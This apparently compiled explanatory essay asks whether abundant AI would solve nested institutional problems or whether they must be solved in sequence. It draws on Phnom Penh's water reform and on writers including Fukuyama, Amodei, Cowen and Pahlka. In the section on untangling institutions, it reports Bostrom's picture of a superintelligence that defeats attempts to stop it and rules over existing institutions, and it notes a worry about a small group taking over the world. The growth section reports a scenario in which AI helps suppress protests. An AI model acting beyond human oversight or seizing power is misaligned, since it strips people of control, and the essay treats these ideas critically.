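# Whether abundant intelligence would untangle nested institutional problems or they must be solved one at a time

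## What nested institutional problems are and what cheap intelligence would change

A nested institutional problem is one that nobody can solve until another rule, incentive or organisation it depends on has changed. Such problems are common in medicine, housing and government. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to solve them once expert thinking becomes abundant. Others expect them to be solved one at a time, as before, because a shortage of thinking was never the obstacle. A city without clean water illustrates the disagreement. Engineers have long known how to treat water and pipe it to houses, yet UNICEF's *Fast facts* (2025) reports that 2.1 billion people, about one in four, lack safely managed drinking water.

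The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, in *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* (2025), recalls an engineer at a leading AI firm who suggested that AI would soon be able to bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that we already know how to design a good water system, and lists the people who stand in its way. Customers do not want to pay higher charges. Unionised workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and business owners object to months of dug-up streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices.

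### Which obstacle has to move first

Fukuyama does not rank these obstacles, but they can be ordered by asking what each party is waiting for. Spiller and Savedoff do this for Latin American utilities in *Government Opportunism and the Provision of Water*, a chapter from the late 1990s. Most of a water company's capital is in pipes that have no other use, so the company will keep running at any price that covers its day-to-day costs. Politicians can therefore win votes by holding charges down, which leaves the company dependent on the treasury for investment. Maintenance suffers first, because a strong lobby protects wages, and the service gets worse. Customers who see a wasteful utility refuse to pay more until the service improves, and the finance minister sees little reason to put scarce funds into a badly run organisation. In Honduras, revenue per connection covered about half of operating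 costs, and the average system ran for ten hours a day. Spiller and Savedoff call this a low-level equilibrium, meaning a bad state that lasts because nobody in it has an interest in changing position.

The obstacles are therefore circular. Charges can't rise until service improves, service can't improve without money, and the money has to come from higher charges or from a minister who is waiting for better management. There is no natural first step, so something outside the circle has to break it.

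That is roughly what happened in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia. *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (Biswas and Tortajada, 2009) describes a utility that in 1993 supplied water for ten hours a day and could not account for an estimated 72 per cent of the water it treated. French and Japanese grants paid for early repairs, so the work did not have to wait for money from customers or the treasury. The prime minister backed the utility's new director, Ek Sonn Chan, when he insisted that the rich, the powerful and government bodies pay their bills or lose their supply. By 1995 water ran around the clock. The utility raised its charges only after service had improved, in 1997 and 2001, according to Development Asia's *How Phnom Penh Improved Water Services through Pricing Reforms*. It had planned a third increase but never needed it, because by then it was collecting more of its bills and losing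 less of its water.

Applied to Fukuyama's list, the Phnom Penh order would start with protection from the armed sellers and control over the staff, since either group can wreck the works. Money from outside the ring would come next, then the digging, then the higher charges. The sellers' trade shrinks as the pipes arrive. Poor households that joined the Phnom Penh network spent nearly 80 per cent less on water than they had paid to private vendors. This order is a reconstruction from one city and a handful of Latin American cases, and another city might need a different one. In Phnom Penh the armed resistance came from a customer. Chan described him to the Phnom Penh Post's *On tap* as a three-star general with thirty bodyguards and an unmetered water connection.

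### Nested problems and complementary reforms

Reform B is nested behind reform A if nobody can carry out B until A is in place, however much B would be worth. Nesting is easy to confuse with complementarity, which can also make single reforms fail. Let V(A) and V(B) be the gains from carrying out each reform alone, and V(A,B) the gain from carrying out both. The reforms are complementary when V(A,B) is greater than V(A) + V(B). In the extreme case, V(A) and V(B) are both zero.

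Phnom Penh's water utility had both kinds of problem. Its meters, bills and penalties were complementary. In a customer survey begun in 1994, the utility found 13,901 households that received water but no bill, and thousands more that paid bills but received no water. A utility earns nothing from metering water it doesn't bill for, and little from bills that the army can ignore. It can, however, start on meters, bills and penalties in the same week. The tariff increase had to wait until service improved, and working on everything at once would not have brought it forward much. Biswas and Tortajada credit the success to work on all the issues "concurrently", which is true of most of what they describe but not of the tariff increase.

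Spiller and Savedoff describe a case that is better read as complementary than as nested, although it looks nested. Between 1979 and 1989 the Inter-American Development Bank attached clauses to its electricity loans that required borrowers to maintain their rates. Across 23 loans in 12 countries, rates had risen by an average of 7.2 per cent before approval and fell by an average of 1.5 per cent after it. The governments could raise prices, but they could not make the increase last while the old way of setting prices survived.

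The distinction matters a good deal for how much abundant intelligence could help. Complementary reforms need to be made together, and working out which ones to include is partly a matter of analysis. Nested problems need to be solved one after another, which takes at least as long as all the steps added together, however well they are planned.

### Constraints, vetoes and wasted skill

The binding constraint is the shortage that limits the result now, so relieving any other shortage changes little. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) gives the term a precise meaning. It treats an economy as a set of distortions, each of which holds some activity away from its best level. Easing one distortion affects welfare directly, and also indirectly through all the others, and the indirect effect may be harmful. Because the indirect effects are very hard to work out in advance,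 the paper advises reformers to target the distortion with the largest direct effect, which it calls binding. In Phnom Penh, the water utility had no alum, the chemical it needed to treat its water, and could not pay for any. But the staff stole and sold whatever alum did arrive, so more alum would have done limited good until somebody stopped the theft.

Tsebelis's *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) defines a veto player as an individual or group that must agree before the status quo can change. The finance minister is one if the water budget needs his signature. A union can come close to being one. Spiller and Savedoff report that in Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras, the union in effect helped to run the water company. Customers have no formal say, but in Tucumán, Argentina, they revolted against a price increase, many stopped paying, and the operator eventually lost its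 licence. The armed sellers can stop the work even though nobody needs their consent.

Expertise is misallocated when it would do more good elsewhere. Phnom Penh's utility had only five engineers in 1992, and it wasted much of the skill it had. According to Biswas and Tortajada, an estimated 80 per cent of the staff worked less than two hours a day. Staff who could tap a main pipe sold illegal connections for $5,000 each according to Biswas and Tortajada, or $1,000 according to Development Asia. At salaries of $15 to $20 a month, even the lower price was more than four years' pay. The customer survey, by contrast, put underused people to better use. A French consulting firm had a two-year contract that would have covered half of one district. Chan instead borrowed 100 underemployed people from the city government, trained them, and completed the whole survey within a year.

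### Knowledge, motive and authority

A problem may stay unsolved because people lack the knowledge, the motive, or the authority to solve it. Phnom Penh in 1993 was short of all three, so its experience shows how each gap closed.

Knowledge came fastest. The maps of the pipes had disappeared under the Khmer Rouge, and most of the staff could not read a meter accurately. Consultants working for the Japanese aid agency arrived in February 1993 and delivered a master plan within ten months; other donors then had to fit their projects to it. Motive took longer. The utility's income went into the city's general funds, so there was no reward for collecting bills. A decree of December 1996 let the utility set its own pay, with its board's approval, and gave the director power to hire and fire. The decree also gave the utility much of the authority it had lacked, since it had previously needed the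 city's permission for all its operating expenditure. But the prime minister's support had come earlier and counted for more. *Managing Your Authorizing Environment in a PDIA Process* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016), a working paper on how to carry out reform, argues that change needs authority, especially in hierarchical governments.

Biswas and Tortajada go further, naming competent leadership and political backing as the main reasons for the success and dismissing shortages of money and expertise as "excuses". That is too strong for the early years, when the utility could not afford alum and, as they acknowledge, the outside plan mattered. Their account also relies on the utility's own records and long interviews with its managers, which is another reason for caution. Still, the utility could hire experts once the trade embargo on Cambodia had ended, but it could not buy the prime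 minister's backing.

Abundant intelligence means expert-level cognitive work by machines, available in almost any quantity at low cost. By October 2026 it had arrived in only some fields. AI systems did expert-level work on many well-specified tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, but people still set the goals and often had to step in on longer jobs.

A stuck problem may lack several things, and abundant intelligence directly supplies only knowledge. That knowledge includes more than engineering. Fukuyama writes that the world lacks "an implementation plan" for a given city, and a plan is a product of thought. A capable adviser could work out which groups to compensate, whom to confront and when to raise the charges, as Chan's team did. So intelligence could do more in Fukuyama's own example than his conclusion allows, although a plan that requires the finance minister's consent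 at its second step can't go further until the minister agrees.

Knowledge can also change motives indirectly. In 1996 the utility built a computerised database of its customers, and Development Asia reports that automation helped to end corruption there. Records make theft visible, which makes it risky for employees whose director can dismiss them. The same records may change nothing where the director lacks that power. Abundant intelligence would also be available to the union, the ministry and the water sellers. A newsletter essay, *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?*, imagines a large bureaucracy that uses a brilliant planning system to make better slides defending what it was going to do anyway. The essay offers no evidence that this would happen, but the definition of abundant intelligence does not rule it out.

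### Two questions inside one

Whether abundant intelligence would untangle nested problems or whether people must solve them one at a time is two independent questions. The first is whether intelligence is the scarce input. The second is whether the problems can be worked on in parallel, in packages or only in sequence.

| How the problems can be solved | If intelligence is scarce | If motive or authority is scarce |
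|---|---|---|
| In parallel | Machines help with many problems at once | Each problem waits for its own backer, and none waits for another |
| In packages | Machines work out which reforms belong together | Somebody must have enough power to push the whole package through |
| Only in sequence | Some steps go faster, and the order stays | Little moves until the first blocked step finds a backer |

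The engineer in Fukuyama's story belongs near the top of the middle column. Fukuyama himself is in the right-hand column, though his essay does not commit him to a row. Biswas and Tortajada are also in the right-hand column and favour packages. Spiller and Savedoff are in the same column but closer to sequence, because they hold that attempts to improve management fail without basic institutional change.

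Someone can also believe that intelligence is scarce and very valuable but still expect that some institutional problems must be solved first. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes seriously the prospect that AI will compress decades of progress into years or months. It recommends, among other things, removing bureaucratic obstacles to the use of very capable AI ahead of time.

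Hausmann and colleagues call removing every distortion at once "the technically correct, but practically impossible strategy". It would require complete knowledge of the distortions and the capacity to remove them all. Abundant intelligence might provide some of that knowledge. That would weaken one reason for going one step at a time, which is ignorance of how reforms interact, but a government's limited political capital would still be a reason to do so.

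A fast takeoff is a rise in AI from about human level to far beyond it within months or a few years. Forethought's *Project Ideas* cites the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Abundant intelligence could arrive either way, but the speed matters for reforms that must be made one after another. In Phnom Penh, about four years passed between Chan's appointment and the first increase in charges, and a fast takeoff could begin and end in that time. The city's master plan took ten months of those four years, so a machine that wrote it overnight would have saved less than a year, unless it also shortened the repairs or the wait for customers to notice them.

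## The case that abundant intelligence would untangle institutions

The four years in Phnom Penh were how long people needed. Some who expect machines far more capable than any person doubt that such delays, or the quarrels behind them, would continue once those machines arrive. They see a stuck institution as a failure of coordination, in which the parties would all prefer some other arrangement but can't find it or can't trust one another to keep to it. They think much more capable systems could find that arrangement and get the parties to keep to it.

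Few people have argued at length under their own names that abundant intelligence would untangle institutions. The view is mostly informal and appears, for example, in the comments on Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge* (2025). Casper argues that making AI safe is a permanent political struggle. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, which reliably do what their owners want but remain dangerous because of those owners. One commenter doubted that systems vastly more competent than humans would leave us with today's coordination problems, since most of these are "things you can solve by being smarter". Another participant suspected that this would require a small group to take over the world. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that the internet and the spread of democracy had already forced governments to change how they work, and that smarter systems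 would do so again.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom comes close to the same position in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He finds it hard to think of a problem that it could not solve or at least help us solve, and he lists disease, poverty and environmental destruction among those it could end. Helping could mean much less than solving, but Bostrom also explains that the first superintelligence would get its authority from its power, since it might be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) reaches a similar position by considering coordination problems. He describes competitions in which everyone must sacrifice something they value or lose to those who do, and he puts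 his hope in a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to end the competition on humanity's behalf.

The strong version therefore conflates two claims: that intelligent systems would help the existing parties agree, and that a system would rule them. A ruler that nobody could resist would not need the finance minister's signature, but it would override institutions rather than untangle them. The outcome would then depend on its goals, and Bostrom himself warns that its makers might build it to serve only themselves.

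The claim about agreement works best when the parties want the same thing. A forum post, *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*, argues that basically nobody wants the world to end, so if people end it, it will be because they handled collective action badly. The premise that everyone wants the same outcome is plausible for extinction but only partly true of a bad water supply. Customers and the utility might both prefer good service at a higher price, and a capable adviser could draft a contract under which charges rise only once the taps run all day. But the armed sellers prefer dry taps, and a cleverer adviser would not change that, because they already understand the situation well enough.

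### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a more moderate version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can carry out long tasks by itself, with millions of copies running at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He kept this definition in a later essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such AI would be more capable than abundant intelligence, which need only match experts, but far less powerful than Bostrom's unstoppable ruler.

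Amodei thinks it equally wrong to expect such systems to transform the world within days and to expect them to add very little. To judge the cases in between, he borrows the economic idea of marginal return, which is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI with this passage, so the question has drawn interest outside the AI industry. Amodei guesses at five factors that can limit how much intelligence helps.

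| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | A way round it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system even a far better forecaster sees only slightly further ahead | None in general |
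| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Improve the clinical trial system, or create places where trials involve less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

His main claim, in the last column, is that the other factors severely limit intelligence at first, but over time intelligence "increasingly routes around" them, even though they never fully disappear.

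Nested institutional problems all fall under the factor Amodei calls constraints from humans. His examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically but then ran into regulation or misplaced fear. He adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get its way. This matters more than he suggests, because it rules out the shortest routes and leaves only those that need somebody's permission or a gap in the rules.

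He is less confident where institutions are a larger part of the problem. In biology he expects AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. He is less sure that it can bring economic growth to poor countries, where human constraints and complexity matter more and where corruption and poverty worsen each other. He doubts an AI could plan a whole economy and thinks governments should not let it try. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. AI can help both sides of a conflict, and better propaganda and surveillance would especially help autocrats. He thinks AI might come to favour democracy if democracies control the most powerful systems, but that people would have to fight for this.

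### Expertise, copies and know-how

Most simply, abundant intelligence could help by bringing expertise to places that have little of it. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century, and Amodei credits planners who used a few policies well, such as promoting exports. He suggests that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. For individual citizens, he imagines an AI assistant that helps them claim everything the law already grants them and comply with confusing rules.

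The AI finance minister needs a government that wants growth more than it wants whatever the present policy protects, and Amodei admits that some governments would be sceptical. The citizen's assistant needs much less, because the citizen already has the motive and the legal right to claim, and only the office that pays the claim can get in the way. Cheap expertise should help most when the person who receives it can act on it alone, and field experiments can test this.

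A second advantage is that copies can work on many problems at once. Amodei estimates that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these drive more than half of its progress. Many came later than they needed to. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Since many, perhaps most, such discoveries don't depend on one another, enough talented researchers could pursue them at the same time, and he expects at least a tenfold speed-up. He is open to a much larger one over five to ten years, but very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some discoveries do depend on earlier ones and experiments have to be repeated.

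Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher on computing and economic growth, takes the idea further in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023). Engineers who now launch one rocket, watch it blow up and try again a year later could launch tens or hundreds of designs at nearly the same time. This is wasteful, but a rich enough society could afford it, and engineers can often learn as much from parallel trials as from sequential ones.

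A government could copy this by trying fifty ways of charging for water in fifty towns. Each town would need a mayor who wanted the trial and had the power to run it. The trials would also have to be independent of one another and of any unsolved problem, which is true of most of Amodei's discoveries but not of nested problems. If customers everywhere refuse to pay more until service improves, all fifty schemes are held up by the same problem.

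The economics writer Noah Smith suggests in his newsletter *Noahpinion* (2026) that AI could help firms acquire know-how that nobody has written down, which is harder to copy than expertise from a textbook. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were enlarged to the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No single person at Zeiss could explain how, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Chinese refiners of rare earths have built up similar tricks over four decades, which is one reason why other countries can't refine as cheaply. Smith suggests that American refiners could fill their plants with sensors and give workers smart glasses and gloves that record everything they do. AI would turn the recordings into small suggestions, and the plant would keep those that worked. This would let firms that had fallen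 behind catch up much faster.

Smith chose this example because it requires handling a lot of data quickly, not superhuman reasoning. He thinks being smarter may bring diminishing returns. He also thinks that machines smarter than people are already here and that everyday life has hardly changed, so the catching up is a forecast. It assumes an owner who profits from improvement and can tell the staff to wear the glasses. A private refinery with foreign rivals probably has such an owner, but Phnom Penh's water company in 1993 did not. The employees who sold illegal connections there had plenty of tacit knowledge about the pipes and strong reasons not to wear the glasses.

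Smith also suggests that economies and political systems may follow regularities too diffuse for any person to grasp or explain, as human language seems to, and that AI might learn to use them anyway. If it can, that would weaken the objection of Hausmann and colleagues that nobody can work out a reform's indirect effects in advance. But Smith also quotes the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. Predicting whether a reform coalition will hold is a similar task.

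### Going round the obstacle

A bypass achieves a result without needing the obstructing institution to change. Amodei's simplest example is the mobile phone, which spread across sub-Saharan Africa through the market, without philanthropic campaigns. Treating malaria requires a health service that can reach patients every time they fall ill, but there are several possible bypasses. A single-dose vaccine has to reach each person only once. Infecting mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them carrying the disease, or wiping them out with a gene drive (an engineered gene that spreads through a wild population), would take one or a few central actions and would not involve patients.

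Each step down that list reduces the number of people who have to cooperate and gives more power to those who remain. For example, a single health minister could forbid the release of a gene drive, a veto that millions of patients don't collectively have over a vaccine.

Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that individuals tend to adopt health and consumer technologies in the end, whatever they say about them, while the technologies that get truly stuck, like nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. So a bypass is more likely to work when users want the product and can get it without asking permission. Water meets the first condition better than the second. A family could buy a cheap purifier without consulting the utility, the union or the minister, but it would still have to get the water from somebody, which in some cities means the armed sellers.

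### Growth and what it could pay for

Reformers who cannot get round their opponents might buy them out. That takes money, and Besiroglu gives the most optimistic account of where it would come from, which is explosive growth. He defines this as growth of at least ten times the average annual rate of the past century, or about 20 per cent a year, for at least a decade. If AI can do most or all of the tasks that people now do, he puts the chance of such growth at 65 per cent, and Clancy puts it at 10 to 20 per cent.

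Besiroglu's argument starts from a standard model in which output is Y = A × F(K, L), where K is capital, L is labour and A is the stock of ideas. If K and L both double, F doubles too, because the economy can set up a second copy of everything it has. But ideas don't wear out when more people use them, and twice the workers with twice the equipment also produce more new ones, so A rises and output more than doubles. In principle, each round of growth can then finance a larger one. This hasn't happened in modern times because population can't grow by more than a few per cent a year. Digital workers are computations on chips, so investors could add to L as fast as they can build chips and data centres.

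Besiroglu accepts that some tasks might resist automation, but argues that this would slow the process without stopping it. If machines could do 75 per cent of all tasks, he reckons that ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling every human input, and he expects increases at least that large. He adds that investors would target the tasks still limiting progress, because those would be the most valuable to automate. Clancy replies that people have been automating work for more than a century with exactly these incentives, yet American growth has stayed at about 2 per cent. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", including licences, permits, missing data and the time that crops take to grow. Besiroglu ends the debate far from confident, calling anything from 25 to 75 per cent a reasonable estimate.

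Suppose he is right about growth. If a reform brings its winners more money than it costs its opponents, the winners can in principle pay the opponents an amount between the two sums and leave everyone better off. Growth makes such payments easier to afford. An economy that grows by 20 per cent a year is about six times as large after ten years, so a payment that costs 1 per cent of output today would then cost about 0.16 per cent. Bostrom considers the extreme case. If a superintelligence could provide enough, even a tiny share would guarantee everyone a very long and very good life, and there would be less reason to haggle over the rest. New technology can also reduce the opponents' loss. Amodei expects AI-assisted research to make dealing with climate change so much cheaper that many of the objections disappear.

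Compensation is the most direct answer to a shortage of motive, and it might well have satisfied the unionised water workers on Fukuyama's list. It works less well on people who want rank or control, such as the general in Phnom Penh with his thirty bodyguards. L also changes as an economy grows. A person who can block a project can ask for a share of its value, so a richer project may only raise the price of consent. Compensation also requires someone with the authority to collect the money and the credibility to promise future payments. A union that gives up jobs this year in return for a pension paid over thirty years has to trust future governments to keep paying it.

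Growth that depends on a reform also can't pay for that reform in advance. Phnom Penh got round this with French and Japanese grants. Growth elsewhere could fund more such grants, though donors would still have to be willing to give them.

### Pressure on those who refuse

People who refuse a bribe may still give way when they see rivals pulling ahead. Besiroglu grants that regulation has held back nuclear energy and human genetic modification, but he thinks AI may be different because much more is at stake. If AI could multiply output many times over, firms and governments would have strong reasons to remove or work around any obstacles. A ban would also be hard to enforce. He cites estimates that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60 per cent a year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about a ten-thousandth in ten years, and hobbyists could afford to train models that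 only the largest companies can afford to train now.

Amodei describes a version of this pressure between countries. A coalition of democracies would secure a lead in AI and share the benefits with any country that supported its strategy. Countries that stayed out would face a militarily superior bloc and would, he hopes, eventually decide they were better off joining.

Competition motivates people to adopt AI only if they lose something by refusing. A car maker that bans AI from its design office loses customers. A city water company's customers have no rival to switch to. The general loses nothing when a neighbouring country grows faster, and he may gain if his country's isolation keeps him in his post. The finance minister would feel the pressure sooner, through falling revenue or a lost election, though perhaps not before the end of his term.

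Besiroglu also describes a darker way that regulation might yield. Once machines can do most work cheaply, human labour loses much of its value. Strikes then matter less, automated systems could help to suppress protests, and those who profit from AI could end up shaping the rules. This would remove some veto players, including voters, and he calls it very unfortunate. Clancy objects that the whole argument assumes its conclusion. AI must be enormously powerful to overcome regulation, but regulation, scarce data and slow experiments may keep it from becoming that powerful.

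### What cannot wait for superintelligence

Forethought, like the optimists, expects a century's progress within a decade, and it describes AI's total cognitive work as growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. But it holds that an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues the goals people meant it to have, could solve only some of the challenges that such a decade would bring. Some challenges would arrive before the superintelligence did, and others would need solutions that are possible only beforehand, such as reforming slow institutions and agreeing to share power.

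Slow institutions are a problem because people and their schedules don't speed up with technology. Forethought illustrates this by imagining that all the past century's inventions had arrived while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In 2020, American regulators met to consider the first COVID vaccine almost a month after its maker announced the trial results. Forethought suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A superintelligent adviser could have written the notice in a second, but the 15 days would still have had to pass unless someone with the authority had already changed the rule.

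An agreement to share power is even harder to put off. While nobody knows who will control the most capable systems, every party has some reason to sign, because any of them might lose out. Once one party pulls ahead, it has much less to gain from the agreement. It would also control the systems that could draft better terms, but would no longer need those terms.

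## The case that institutional problems must be worked through in sequence

The 15-day notice rule that delayed the vaccine meeting would be easy to change if it were the only obstacle. People who think institutional problems must be solved in sequence believe such a rule is rarely the only obstacle. They expect that anyone who shortened the notice period would soon find something else delaying the meeting, which could not have been fixed until the rule was changed.

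The claim that institutional problems must be worked through in sequence is stronger than the claim that change will be slow. Suppose a city needs five reforms, and each takes six months to prepare and another year to win agreement and show results. If the reforms are independent, the city can start them all together and finish in eighteen months. If each has to wait for the one before, they take seven and a half years. Extra staff and an early start help much less with a sequence than with independent reforms, even slow ones, because the people assigned to the fourth reform have little to do until the third is finished. Some of the best-known arguments for sequence show only that change is slow.

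### Why more thinking may not help

Fukuyama responds to forecasts that superintelligent machines will raise annual growth in advanced economies from 2 or 3 per cent to 10, 15 or 20. He thinks the binding constraint on growth is how intelligence interacts with the material world, where somebody has to make things out of limited resources and get other people to accept them. He rules out a shortage of cognitive ability as that constraint because people collectively have more of it today than ever before.

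His historical comparison proves little, because people could have said the same in 1950, and the world's gains in cognitive ability since then have come with a great deal of growth. His point about politics is better. A superintelligent machine might understand why a city has no clean water, he writes, but would have "no way of overcoming" the opposition. A reader replied beneath the essay that fed-up citizens force their governments to act, and that seeing on the internet how others live adds to their discontent. The reader also argued that investors push change along wherever they see a profit, as they have with American green energy under a hostile president. But investors have less incentive to improve a water system when politicians hold its prices down. Protest can give politicians a reason to act, but nobody can predict when it will happen.

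None of this requires a sequence. Fukuyama comes closer to one when he discusses product design, in which a designer tries an idea, fails and changes the design based on what went wrong. A new benefits system develops in much the same way, because it meets cases that nobody planned for. Fukuyama says no amount of superintelligence will ever be enough to simulate how objects behave in the real world. But a good simulation, even if imperfect, would save designers some failures, and running many trials at once, as Besiroglu proposes for rockets, would save more. A second round of trials would still have to wait for the results of the first.

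### Relieving one constraint tightens the others

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI's capabilities but expects it to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. His first reason is cost disease, the tendency of less productive sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. When factories become more productive and raise wages, barbershops have to raise wages too or lose their barbers, even though each barber cuts no more hair than before. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Tyler Cowen*), he guessed that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations make up about half of the American economy. He doubts they will use AI well and thinks better organisations might take thirty years to replace them.

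Patel objected that cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. If AI could give every barber's shop a thousand times the workers, the shop would not have to compete with Google for staff. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of a more general pattern, in which the marginal return to intelligence falls as it becomes plentiful and other constraints become more limiting. If AI produced good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, for example, the limit would be how fast the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve them.

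Fixing one constraint can reveal another that went unnoticed for years because the first kept activity below its limit. For example, a planning office that can check 60 applications a month draws no complaints while it receives 50. If AI lets architects send in 500, the office becomes the bottleneck. If the city then expands the office, approved schemes pile up because builders can start only 80 a month.

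But people don't have to remove obstacles in the order they start to limit progress. The city could have expanded the office and trained builders while the architects were still learning to use AI. Cowen shows that easing one constraint alone would achieve less than hoped, which supports working on several at once as much as it supports working in sequence.

Opposition to AI is harder to deal with in advance. Cowen expects much more of it once AI visibly changes the world, from people who can see the benefits but raised their children for a different kind of life. Many of them don't yet know they will object, so a government that set money aside to compensate them would have to guess who they were and what they would accept.

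Patel also pointed out that China grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took over, whatever bottlenecks it had. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of about $200 per person. That may make China a poor comparison for rich countries, but many of the places with the worst water and health services are also poor and still have a lot of catching up to do.

Another objection is that Cowen assumes an economy has only so much use for intelligence, a mistake economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy when it is made about jobs. People would find new uses for abundant intelligence, including work on the other bottlenecks, such as designing faster drug trials or simpler permits. The objection is sound up to a point, but somebody still has to adopt the faster trial. Cowen suggests sitting in on a university committee that is planning how to use AI in the curriculum,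 and says it will write a report that "will not be bottlenecked".

He calls his figure of half a percentage point "very much a guess". Compounded, it would make the economy about 16 per cent larger after thirty years and 22 per cent after forty, which is much less than the transformation of the entire world that he says it would bring in that time.

### How 300 options become 300 requirements

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, Jennifer Pahlka (2024) describes what happens to expertise inside a government. Pahlka is a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a think tank, and writes about state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Her term "cascade of rigidity" describes how a flexible law becomes rigid as it passes down through departments and offices, each of which interprets it a little more strictly.

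Her main example is the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which gives government software teams about 300 "controls", or protective measures, to choose from. In theory, a competent team picks those that suit its project and concentrates on implementing and testing them. But several layers of managers must sign off on even a simple website before it can go live. The team may persuade its own supervisor that controls 210 to 244 are irrelevant. The next manager up probably can't judge that and hardly knows the team, but still has to sign, and so does the manager above. Compliance officers, whose job is to protect the agency, remind everyone that after a break-in nobody will care why the team left out those controls.

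Every signatory must approve the shorter list, and if one refuses, the team has to use the full list. If there were five signatories and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the shorter list would be approved only about a third of the time. Pahlka writes that in practice teams routinely have to implement all 300 controls. This adds months or even years and takes time away from testing, so the software ends up less secure.

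This can happen even when nobody in the chain is foolish. A manager gets little credit for an early launch but shares the blame for a break-in. The full list is therefore safer for the manager however small the risk, and even a brilliant security analysis would not change that.

However, AI might greatly reduce the time and labour that the manager's caution requires. Patel told Cowen that if dealing with the FDA takes deference, AI systems will "write the best report the FDA has ever seen". Similarly, a system that could implement and document all 300 controls in a week would remove most of the delay without a change to the rule. This is probably the best reply to Pahlka on FISMA, since much of the burden she describes is skilled labour. The wait for signatures would remain, and she notes that papers can take a long time just to reach senior officials.

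### Rules that block one another

Cases are harder where several rules interact. President Biden's executive order on AI, in force when Pahlka wrote, required agencies to consult the public and to study whether an AI system would affect some groups unfairly. She expected agencies to model the consultation on formal rule-making, which takes four years on average according to the Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor.

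The fairness studies need data that agencies often can't get. After a 2021 order on racial equity, a review of 25 agencies found that 21 had serious trouble with the data they needed. Pahlka mainly blames older laws, such as the Privacy Act of 1974, which protects personal records, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which limits the burden that agencies' forms and questions place on the public. Agencies need specialists to work within those laws, but a long-standing instruction told them to outsource wherever possible, and the hiring process turns good specialists away.

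In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software, and the team that ran it encouraged him to apply for a job. A personnel officer could not match the programming tools on his CV to the job description and rejected him. When the team intervened, Cable was advised to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and then try again. Increasingly senior officials had to step in before the Pentagon hired him.

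An agency that wants to use AI therefore needs a study, the study needs data, and getting the data takes specialists whom the agency struggles to hire. These problems seem nested, with hiring as the first step, and part of the hiring problem required no earlier reform. Personnel officers had assessed candidates alone for so long that many officials wrongly believed the law required it. The US Digital Service and the government's personnel office successfully tested having specialists assess specialists. Good legal advice could have corrected the false belief at any time, and AI could make such advice cheap. Officers also want to follow a process that nobody can criticise, and AI would do less to change that.

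The government relaxed the hiring rules for AI jobs, and the results were still disappointing. The usual explanation is low pay, but easier hiring also exposed an existing obstacle. According to Pahlka, agencies didn't know what they would use AI for, because they had outsourced so much that they no longer understood their own operations. In 2020, she found that none of the 5,000 staff at California's unemployment department understood how its computer systems worked together, though many understood the plan to buy a new system, which the department had been working on for eleven years.

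Pahlka wants Congress to ask agencies what is stopping them and then remove it. Her first step for one agency was only a fund that it could spend flexibly. Congress imposes tight controls because it doesn't trust agencies, and the controls make agencies less competent, which gives Congress less reason to trust them. Small successes could reverse this. She points to the tax authority, which built a free filing tool with its own team. Of the users surveyed, 86 per cent said the tool had increased their trust in the agency.

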